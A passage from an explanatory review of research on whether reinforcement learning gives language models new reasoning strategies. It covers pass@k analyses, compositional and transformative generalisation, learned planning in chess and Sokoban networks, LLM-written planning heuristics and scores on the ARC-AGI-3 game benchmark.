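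$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs exclude it, so pass@2 is 0.5. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so it is noisiest at the largest $k$, where the two accounts differ most.

A high pass@$k$ can also reflect lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a model that could rule out most of the numbers would have a higher chance. Programming problems are less prone to this, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

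### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an influential case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models before reinforcement learning (base models) and after it on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

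In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5 points, mostly late in training. But in a comparison of six algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model at pass@256.

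The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model missed, but failed on four that the base model solved.

To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning. They then read every correct response to the hardest of the 18 that remained. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. The trained model had valid solutions to four of the six it got right. A response with a sound method can still reach the right answer partly by luck. In one that the paper prints as correct, the model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead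 of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel.

The paper's broader claim, that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths, has weaker support. Part of the evidence is a test, on two problems, of the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's responses. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would change the result.

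### ProRL and later counts

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which used longer training on more varied tasks, argues that reinforcement learning can add strategies to a language model. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, it presents evidence that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, say that this improvement occurred on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They also point out that large, mixed training sets make it hard to isolate how a model finds a new strategy.

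Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom also worked on ProRL, reached a less optimistic conclusion in *The Invisible Leash?*. They counted gains and losses separately and found that more questions lost their verified solutions after reinforcement learning than gained one. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for GRPO, which lost 6.3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a model had failed at pass@256. Some became solvable during training, but the total number of solvable problems did not reflect this because a larger number stopped being solvable.

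These results weaken the argument based on falling totals, since a model can gain some solutions while losing more. But some of the turnover must be due to chance. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average. It has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a set of 256 attempts, so if the same model were sampled twice, only one of the two sets would contain a solution about 46 per cent of the time. Sampling the base model twice would show how many of the "new" solutions come from training.

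Coverage can also rise. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school arithmetic problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They still conclude that training only sharpened the model, partly because planted reasoning errors could be detected from its internal activity about equally well at every checkpoint. But that result concerns error detection, and simple sharpening does not explain the rise in pass@256. Lucky guesses might explain part of it, because the answers are short numbers.

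Training history may explain some of the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. The paper suggests that fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions, leaving less to discover.

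### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Totals over a mixed set of problems do not show what kind of solution is new. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, generate mathematics problems that separate three kinds of novelty, using categories from Margaret Boden's work on creativity:

- Exploratory problems are harder instances of a familiar type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one.
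- Compositional problems combine skills that the model practised separately.
- Transformative problems look familiar but need a different method.

One transformative problem asks how many words of length $n$ someone can make from three letters, with $n-1$ copies of each. In training, the model can list cases by how often one letter appears. Here, counting all $3^n$ words and subtracting the three that use only one letter is much quicker, and gives $3^n - 3$.

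Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems in each setting. Accuracy on harder problems also improved, but unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and 53 points above it. On geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on greatest-common-divisor problems at the two easiest levels raised accuracy at the third level only from 6 to 10 per cent, and accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3 per cent.

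Combining skills was harder. Accuracy on one individual skill, involving rotated polygons, rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent, but accuracy on most problems that combined two skills rose by about 6 points or less. The largest gain for any pair was 15 points, and it shrank when either skill was replaced with a neighbouring one.

On problems that needed a new method, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. Accuracy rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method on variants simple enough for it to work. In another, about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 70 to 40 per cent. Practising the familiar method seems to have displaced whatever the model had been doing to solve the unfamiliar ones.

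OMEGA tests whether a model can invent the method it needs at test time, when nothing in its training rewarded that method. If the model fails, reinforcement learning might still be able to find the method when training rewards it.

### A task family the model had never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* introduces DELTA, a benchmark that addresses that question. It includes a set of puzzles based on the 2010 game Manufactoria, in which robots carry strips of coloured tape. The model writes a program that removes colours from the front of the tape, adds colours to the end and sends each robot to the right place. Sun and colleagues devised a new text syntax and new puzzles, so the exact solutions could not have been in the pretraining data.

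In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Its average success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,300, but that is far too low to notice in ordinary use.

Direct reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned a reward of 0, and GRPO can only learn from differences in reward between attempts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps before progress stopped, with under 0.01 per cent of programs fully correct. They then resumed training from an early checkpoint of this stage, using the original all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent, including on the test puzzles.

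This result is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only make complete solutions more frequent. The model may never have produced a full solution before training, but it did produce programs that passed some tests, and partial credit let the algorithm build on them. The designers supplied the tests but no example solutions.

The procedure failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero despite partial credit. Practice on some other puzzles could replace the partial credit. Puzzles about recognising colour patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, while equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits did not. This supports choosing training environments for what they share with the target rather than for difficulty alone.

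Sun and colleagues also tested the three kinds of novelty with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training covered six separate features, such as gravity and a rotating container.

| Kind of test | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Under 10% |
| Features in new combinations | 60–70% in the reported cases |
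| Special cases, such as perfectly periodic paths | Near zero |

Performance on the combinations was much better than in OMEGA. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can combine two features by merging two pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems required a new line of reasoning. The last row is weaker evidence about new methods than the mathematics results, because an accurate simulator should handle a periodic path like any other, and numerical errors in unusual cases could also explain the failures.

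### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning creates new skills by combining old ones. In their test, a model predicts the result of transforming a string. For example, if $g$ doubles the last letter and $f$ reverses the string, then $f(g(\text{abc}))$ is "ccba". They conclude that a model can learn composition during reinforcement learning and that this is a new skill.

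The string experiment and OMEGA may have produced different results because their training data differed. OMEGA's training contained only separate skills, while *Composition-RL* (2026) describes the string experiment as training on compositional data. *Composition-RL* found that training on combinations of two problems also improved accuracy on combinations of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69 per cent on three-part problems, compared with 40 per cent for one trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

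Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of a model's solutions to a task that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle longer lists of numbers and arrangements of operations that were not in its training data. It remained unreliable on some arrangements that required no more levels of calculation than ones it solved reliably, so length alone does not explain the difficulty.

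*Select and Improve* (2026) questions whether reinforcement learning can teach composition without earlier examples of it. The experiments used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper describes this finding as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

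Differences in the starting success rate could explain the conflict. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3 per cent with direct reinforcement learning. Supervised training on compositions brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 with half the training budget of the direct run. With a more restricted set of functions, accuracy rose from 48 to 61 per cent. Reinforcement learning made progress once correct attempts were common enough to learn from, but the supervised examples supplied most of the ability.

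### Checking every step

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language of rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what its pretraining data contained. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". After the model learned to apply single rules, they used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to one symbol, rewarding only the correct final symbol.

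The model's output could not exceed 256 tokens, which is too short to write out solutions to the harder problems one rule at a time. To solve those problems, the model generally needed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly. No shortcut had appeared in pretraining. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

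A program could check each rewrite, so Abdulsalam and colleagues could see how this happened. The model first improved at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts then became more common and overtook single-rule steps after about 12,500 training iterations. By the end, most valid shortcuts were repeats of earlier ones. This meets the criteria for a new strategy better than a rise in pass@$k$ does, because the strategy can be described, was absent from pretraining and was used repeatedly.

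They also compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts and discards the failures. Both methods tried many shortcuts, but rejection fine-tuning kept far more invalid ones. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a particular shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO's push towards the shortcut is then proportional to

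$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of 4 successes and nine of 12 failures, the difference between the two rates is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, so it trains the model to imitate the shortcut along with the rest of the successful response that contains it.

The new strategies are compressed versions of rules the model had already learned, so they are closer to OMEGA's compositional category than to its transformative one. Much of the problems' difficulty for the pretrained model also came from the length limit. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits. After training, 16 attempts were enough for it to produce valid compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training. It also used one type of shortcut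 that training had never required.

### The solutions a model starts from

If reinforcement learning builds on what a model sometimes does, the examples used in fine-tuning should affect what it can learn later. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested this in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. From the same pool of correct solutions, they selected one set with varied sequences of reasoning steps and another with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo3-7B on each set, then trained both copies with the same reinforcement learning on RLVE's automatically checked puzzles.

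On environments held out from fine-tuning, the copy trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher than the other copy at pass@8. Across all environments, it solved 1,133 problems that the other copy missed, and missed 53 that the other copy solved. These figures come from single runs. Reinforcement learning included the held-out environments for both copies, so the result does not show generalisation to environments absent from all training. Because the comparison is between two fine-tuned models, it is evidence about how to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, not about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

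The size of the lead also depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose the similar solutions from one dense region of the pool, so they were less varied than a random selection would be. On three published collections of solutions, their method beat random selection and several other ways of choosing examples, but by smaller margins.

They suggest that varied examples help by giving reinforcement learning more problems to learn from. For a problem with success rate $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

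$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts give mixed results, with some successes and some failures, is about 8 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent, but under 0.1 per cent when $p$ is 0.01 per cent. In a test before reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7 per cent of problems, compared with 46.9 per cent for one fine-tuned on similar solutions. The test used only 64 problems, so the difference is five problems.

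Another of their experiments compares the effects of varied solutions and varied environments. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions written by one or more other models, trained it on a different collection of puzzles, and tested it on held-out puzzles from that collection. Using twelve models instead of one to write the solutions raised pass@64 by about 18 points. Increasing the number of fine-tuning environments from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when twelve models had written the solutions.

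## How a heuristic can be derived, and whether trained networks do it

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only after an attempt has earned reward for at least part of it. A heuristic can also be derived from a problem's rules, before anyone has attempted the problem. The best-understood method is problem relaxation, which Judea Pearl analysed in his textbook *Heuristics* (1984). It means dropping a constraint, solving the easier problem, and using the cost of that solution to estimate the cost of solving the original.

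An agent in a maze can estimate the distance still to go by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line to the goal. If the maze has locked doors and the agent has a map, it could ignore only the locks and measure the shortest route with every door open, which gives a closer estimate.

### Relaxing a sliding-tile puzzle

The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty square in a 3-by-3 frame. Suppose only the top row is out of order:

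$$\begin{matrix} 2 & 3 & 1 \\ 4 & 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 & \square \end{matrix} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \begin{matrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 4 & 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 & \square \end{matrix}$$

A tile may move from one square to another only if the squares are neighbours and the target square is empty. Dropping one or both of these conditions gives three easier puzzles:

- Without either condition, each tile can go straight to its place in one move. Three tiles are out of place, so the estimate is 3.
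- If the target square need not be empty, tiles can slide over one another, but still only one square at a time. Tiles 2 and 3 need one move each and tile 1 needs two, so the estimate is 4.
- If the squares need not be neighbours, any tile can jump into the gap. Tile 1 jumps to the bottom corner, then 3, 2 and 1 jump home, so the estimate is again 4.

All three estimates are lower bounds. Dropping a condition adds solutions and removes none, so every legal solution also solves the relaxed puzzle. The cheapest relaxed solution therefore cannot cost more than the cheapest legal one:

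$$h(s) = \min_{\text{relaxed solutions}} \text{cost} \;\le\; \min_{\text{legal solutions}} \text{cost} = h^*(s)$$

The search algorithm A* uses such estimates to decide which position to explore next. It picks the position with the lowest total $f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$, where $g(s)$ is the number of moves made so far and $h(s)$ is the estimate. At the start only tiles 6 and 8 can move, and moving either one takes it a square away from its place. The total distance rises to 5, so $f = 1 + 5 = 6$, and after one step of search we know that the solution takes at least six moves. Counting misplaced tiles would give only $1 + 4 = 5$. When A* picks a solved position, every unfinished route has a lower bound at least as high as the length of that solution, so none can be shorter.

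A useful relaxation has to be quick to solve. If we dropped no conditions, the estimates would be perfect, but computing each one would mean solving the original puzzle. The estimate also depends much more on the rules than on the goal. Total distance works for any target arrangement, so the same formula can be used for many tasks. But if a new rule let tiles move diagonally, total distance could exceed the number of moves needed, and someone would have to derive a new estimate.

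Software can do some of this by itself. A standard heuristic called $h^{\text{FF}}$ works for any problem written in a formal planning language. It ignores whatever an action makes false, so a tile that moves counts as being in its old square as well as its new one. It solves this relaxed problem only approximately, so its estimates are not always lower bounds. A planning program can use it to produce an estimate for a puzzle it has never encountered, without any training. This counts as heuristic generation, but the relaxation is always the same, and someone has to write down the rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar maze would have to discover.

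### Simulation, context and written programs

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can search by simulation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuZero, which applies Monte Carlo tree search to a model of its environment. The search tries many sequences of actions inside the model, spends more time on the promising ones, and uses the estimated value of the resulting positions to choose the next action. This produces a good action for one position, but the agent gains a lasting heuristic only if training then copies the results into the policy. In a new environment the model's predictions may be wrong, and searching longer does not correct them.

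An agent that adapts in context does not need to start with a correct model. It could in principle find a rule of thumb by trial and error, but AdA's tests did not require this, because the form of the rules was always familiar.

Language models can write a heuristic as a program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tried this in eight planning domains, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. For each domain, they asked a model 25 times for a function that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. They then ran a standard search with each function on 99 training tasks and kept the function that solved the most. The search considers only legal actions, so a bad function can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan.

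The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. The largest blocks task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. Functions written by the model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for $h^{\text{FF}}$ in the same software and 120 for search without a heuristic. Most of the gain came from three domains. In Sokoban, DeepSeek R1's function solved 30 tasks and $h^{\text{FF}}$ solved 31.

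The function for blocks adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. A block resting on two misplaced ones counts twice, so the function can overestimate, and the search may return a plan that is longer than necessary.

These results show that a language model can turn a description of rules into a heuristic that works on much larger problems. They are weaker evidence that it can do so for an unfamiliar problem. Stacks of blocks and Sokoban are standard test problems in artificial intelligence, and the model may have read about heuristics for them. The prompt also included two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. However, Corrêa and colleagues point out that the functions for blocks and for one other domain did not use the known efficient strategies, which is some evidence against simple recall.

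Corrêa and colleagues never returned a function to the model for improvement, whereas FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, fed its best programs back to the language model. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system for designing algorithms more generally. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the selection also maintains variety, using measures such as program length, so that the population does not settle on one idea too early.

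The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms from the original system now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

People still define much of the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The loop also needs a scorer that can judge many attempts. An agent that gets only a few attempts in a new environment has no such scorer unless it can build a reliable simulation.

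| Method | What people supply | What the system supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation in planning software | Rules, goal and the kind of constraint to drop | An estimate for each position |
| Search by simulation, as in MuZero | Search procedure and training environment | A learned model and an action for the current position |
| In-context adaptation | Range of training tasks | A guess at the current task's rules, and behaviour to suit it |
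| Program search | Problem statement, starting program and scorer | New programs and improvements to them |

### Networks that look ahead

A trained network might use one of these methods even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers test this by looking for the relevant information inside the network and then altering it.

A chess network could choose moves by looking ahead, or by recognising patterns such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. To distinguish between these, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's separate search program. The network had learned by imitating search results from an earlier version. It is a transformer that processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens, so researchers can examine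 its internal activity square by square. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not, since these were most likely to require look-ahead.

Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original one. If this changed the network's output, the square held information the network was using. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a sequence is the first player's second turn. Patching the square where the third move would land had a large average effect, equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Among squares without an obvious role, even the most influential one in each puzzle had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.

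Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In a given position, its strength is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one number to zero reduced the correct move's odds at least as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict where the third move would land. Its accuracy was 92 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. This result alone would show only that the information is present, but we know from the two interventions that the network uses it.

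The experiments covered unusually difficult positions and only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that even when the network looks ahead, learned priors can keep it from acting on the result.

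The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied provides more complete evidence of planning. It pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, where a careless push can make the level unsolvable. It trained for 250 million steps by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in world model or search procedure. Bush and colleagues would call its behaviour planning only if the agent formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

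The researchers trained probes to predict, from the activity at each square, how the agent would next step onto that square and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board. Routes for the boxes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

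To test whether the agent's plans affected its behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to its internal activity along the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the final layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box along it in 80.6 per cent. With random patterns of similar strength, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. This is direct evidence that the agent acts on its predictions, which the world-model theorems do not establish.

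There is less evidence about unfamiliar levels. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning when there are extra boxes, or when walls appear and disappear. But *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which analyses a Sokoban network in more detail, describes a failure on a 40-by-40 level. The network's plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. A version with adjusted weights got at least halfway through the level, so the original network apparently had a suitable method but could not sustain it over that distance.

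Researchers are looking for similar planning in language models. Earlier work found signs that a model writing poetry represents later words in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links hidden planning to model size, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses interventions to locate it.

### Networks that rely on partial rules

Other networks get the right answers without anything like a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the parts of each model that mattered, and then the individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, the main model they studied, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to explain most of the performance.

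Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active in subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Suppose another neuron boosts answers ending in 8 and a third boosts answers below 165. Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158, the correct answer, gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

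The researchers then disabled the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Disabling neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. These interventions show that the rules help to cause the answers.

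The result covers only models that had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, and that read each number as a single token rather than as separate digits. A model that writes out its working can carry digits from one column to the next. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might behave differently.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer, about the same size as the chess network, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is

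$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn this. Instead, after seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of them $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

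That comparison may be somewhat unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit when the sun is far heavier, so the positions provide little information about that mass, which is part of the formula. This does not explain the whole failure, because distance can be calculated from the positions, yet three of the five formulas omitted it.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models they fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got squares wrong, but the predicted boards frequently had the same legal next moves as the real ones. The models seemed to recover only as much of the board as their original task required.

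Unlike the other three inspection studies, this one did not alter the network's internal activity. It shows how the model extends its knowledge to a new task, but not which calculations produced its accurate orbits. The failure also depends on the training set-up. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn a correct model of planetary motion if their design favours smooth and continuous predictions. With a long record of earlier positions, they can fit the whole ellipse, so they learn the geometry of the orbit, as Kepler did. When the record is short, it is more useful to learn how the planet's motion changes from moment to moment, so they learn a rule based on forces, as Newton did.

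### From new plans to new heuristics

The chess and Sokoban networks made new plans for new positions, but always under the rules they had trained on. They may have learned during training both how to search and how to judge the results. In Sokoban, for example, players learn not to push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target, because nobody can push it out again. An agent can follow this heuristic in a level it has never seen without being able to derive it.

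Changing the rules would distinguish an agent that understands the reason for a heuristic from one that has only learned to follow it. Suppose the agent could also pull boxes, so that corners were no longer permanent traps. An agent that understood why it had been avoiding corners would stop once it knew it could pull, while an agent with only the learned heuristic would keep avoiding them until further training changed its behaviour. None of the four inspection studies included such a test. The orbit experiment came closest because it gave the model a new task, but the physics stayed the same and the model learned the task through further training.

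Language models that write planning heuristics provide the most direct evidence that a trained system can produce a new heuristic from a statement of rules. Researchers can read the heuristic in the program the model writes, but they can't tell from the program whether the model worked it out from the rules or adapted one it had read. To test this, they could give the model invented rules, then change one rule so that a familiar heuristic stops working. If the model writes a suitable replacement, they could use activation patching to find where it represents the changed rule, and check whether altering that representation changes the heuristic.

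## Unfamiliar tasks and agents in use

The developers of the most capable models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders test these models on tasks kept private or on unsolved problems. The models can't have memorised the answers, but they may have trained on tasks of the same kind.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of 135 small turn-based games in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo command and the ability to select a cell. The player gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

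Each game has at least six levels. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing video games. They also check whether one program could solve two of the games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games are probably too alike.

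A new game of this kind is a bigger change than a new maze from the same program, because the rules and the goal both change. But all the games share the grid, the controls and the series of levels, so a model trained on many similar games could roughly predict what a new one would be like.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

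### Scoring actions against people

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needed on a first attempt. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, gives the official formula for a completed level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is an average that weights each level by its number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes the first three of six levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, scores 0.25 on each of those levels and $0.25 \times (1+2+3)/21$, or about 7 per cent, for the game.

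To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by their number of actions and used the middle count, or the one just above the middle if an even number of people finished. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48 per cent on the public games.

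### Six months of scores

The table shows official scores on the 55 games reserved for commercial models. Alberto gives the figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

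The March figure comes from the April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25 per cent for the same model at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. Both figures are far below the 4.8 per cent that an agent would score by completing only the first level of every six-level game as efficiently as the baseline.

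Some of the early failure may have had little to do with discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an official score of 0.40 per cent, cleared every level of all five. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal. The copies were not exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Still, a model that could not discover rules by acting should have failed the text versions too.

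The foundation's paper argues that perceiving the grid was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game with software from Duke University and 0 per cent without it. However, the software let the model write Python code to extract information from earlier frames, which may have helped it perceive the grid.

### Where the adaptation happens

The software that connects a model to a game is called a harness. It passes on the observations, returns the model's actions, and determines how much of its own past the model can see. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own system for managing context. In Astra's case, this keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra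 on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
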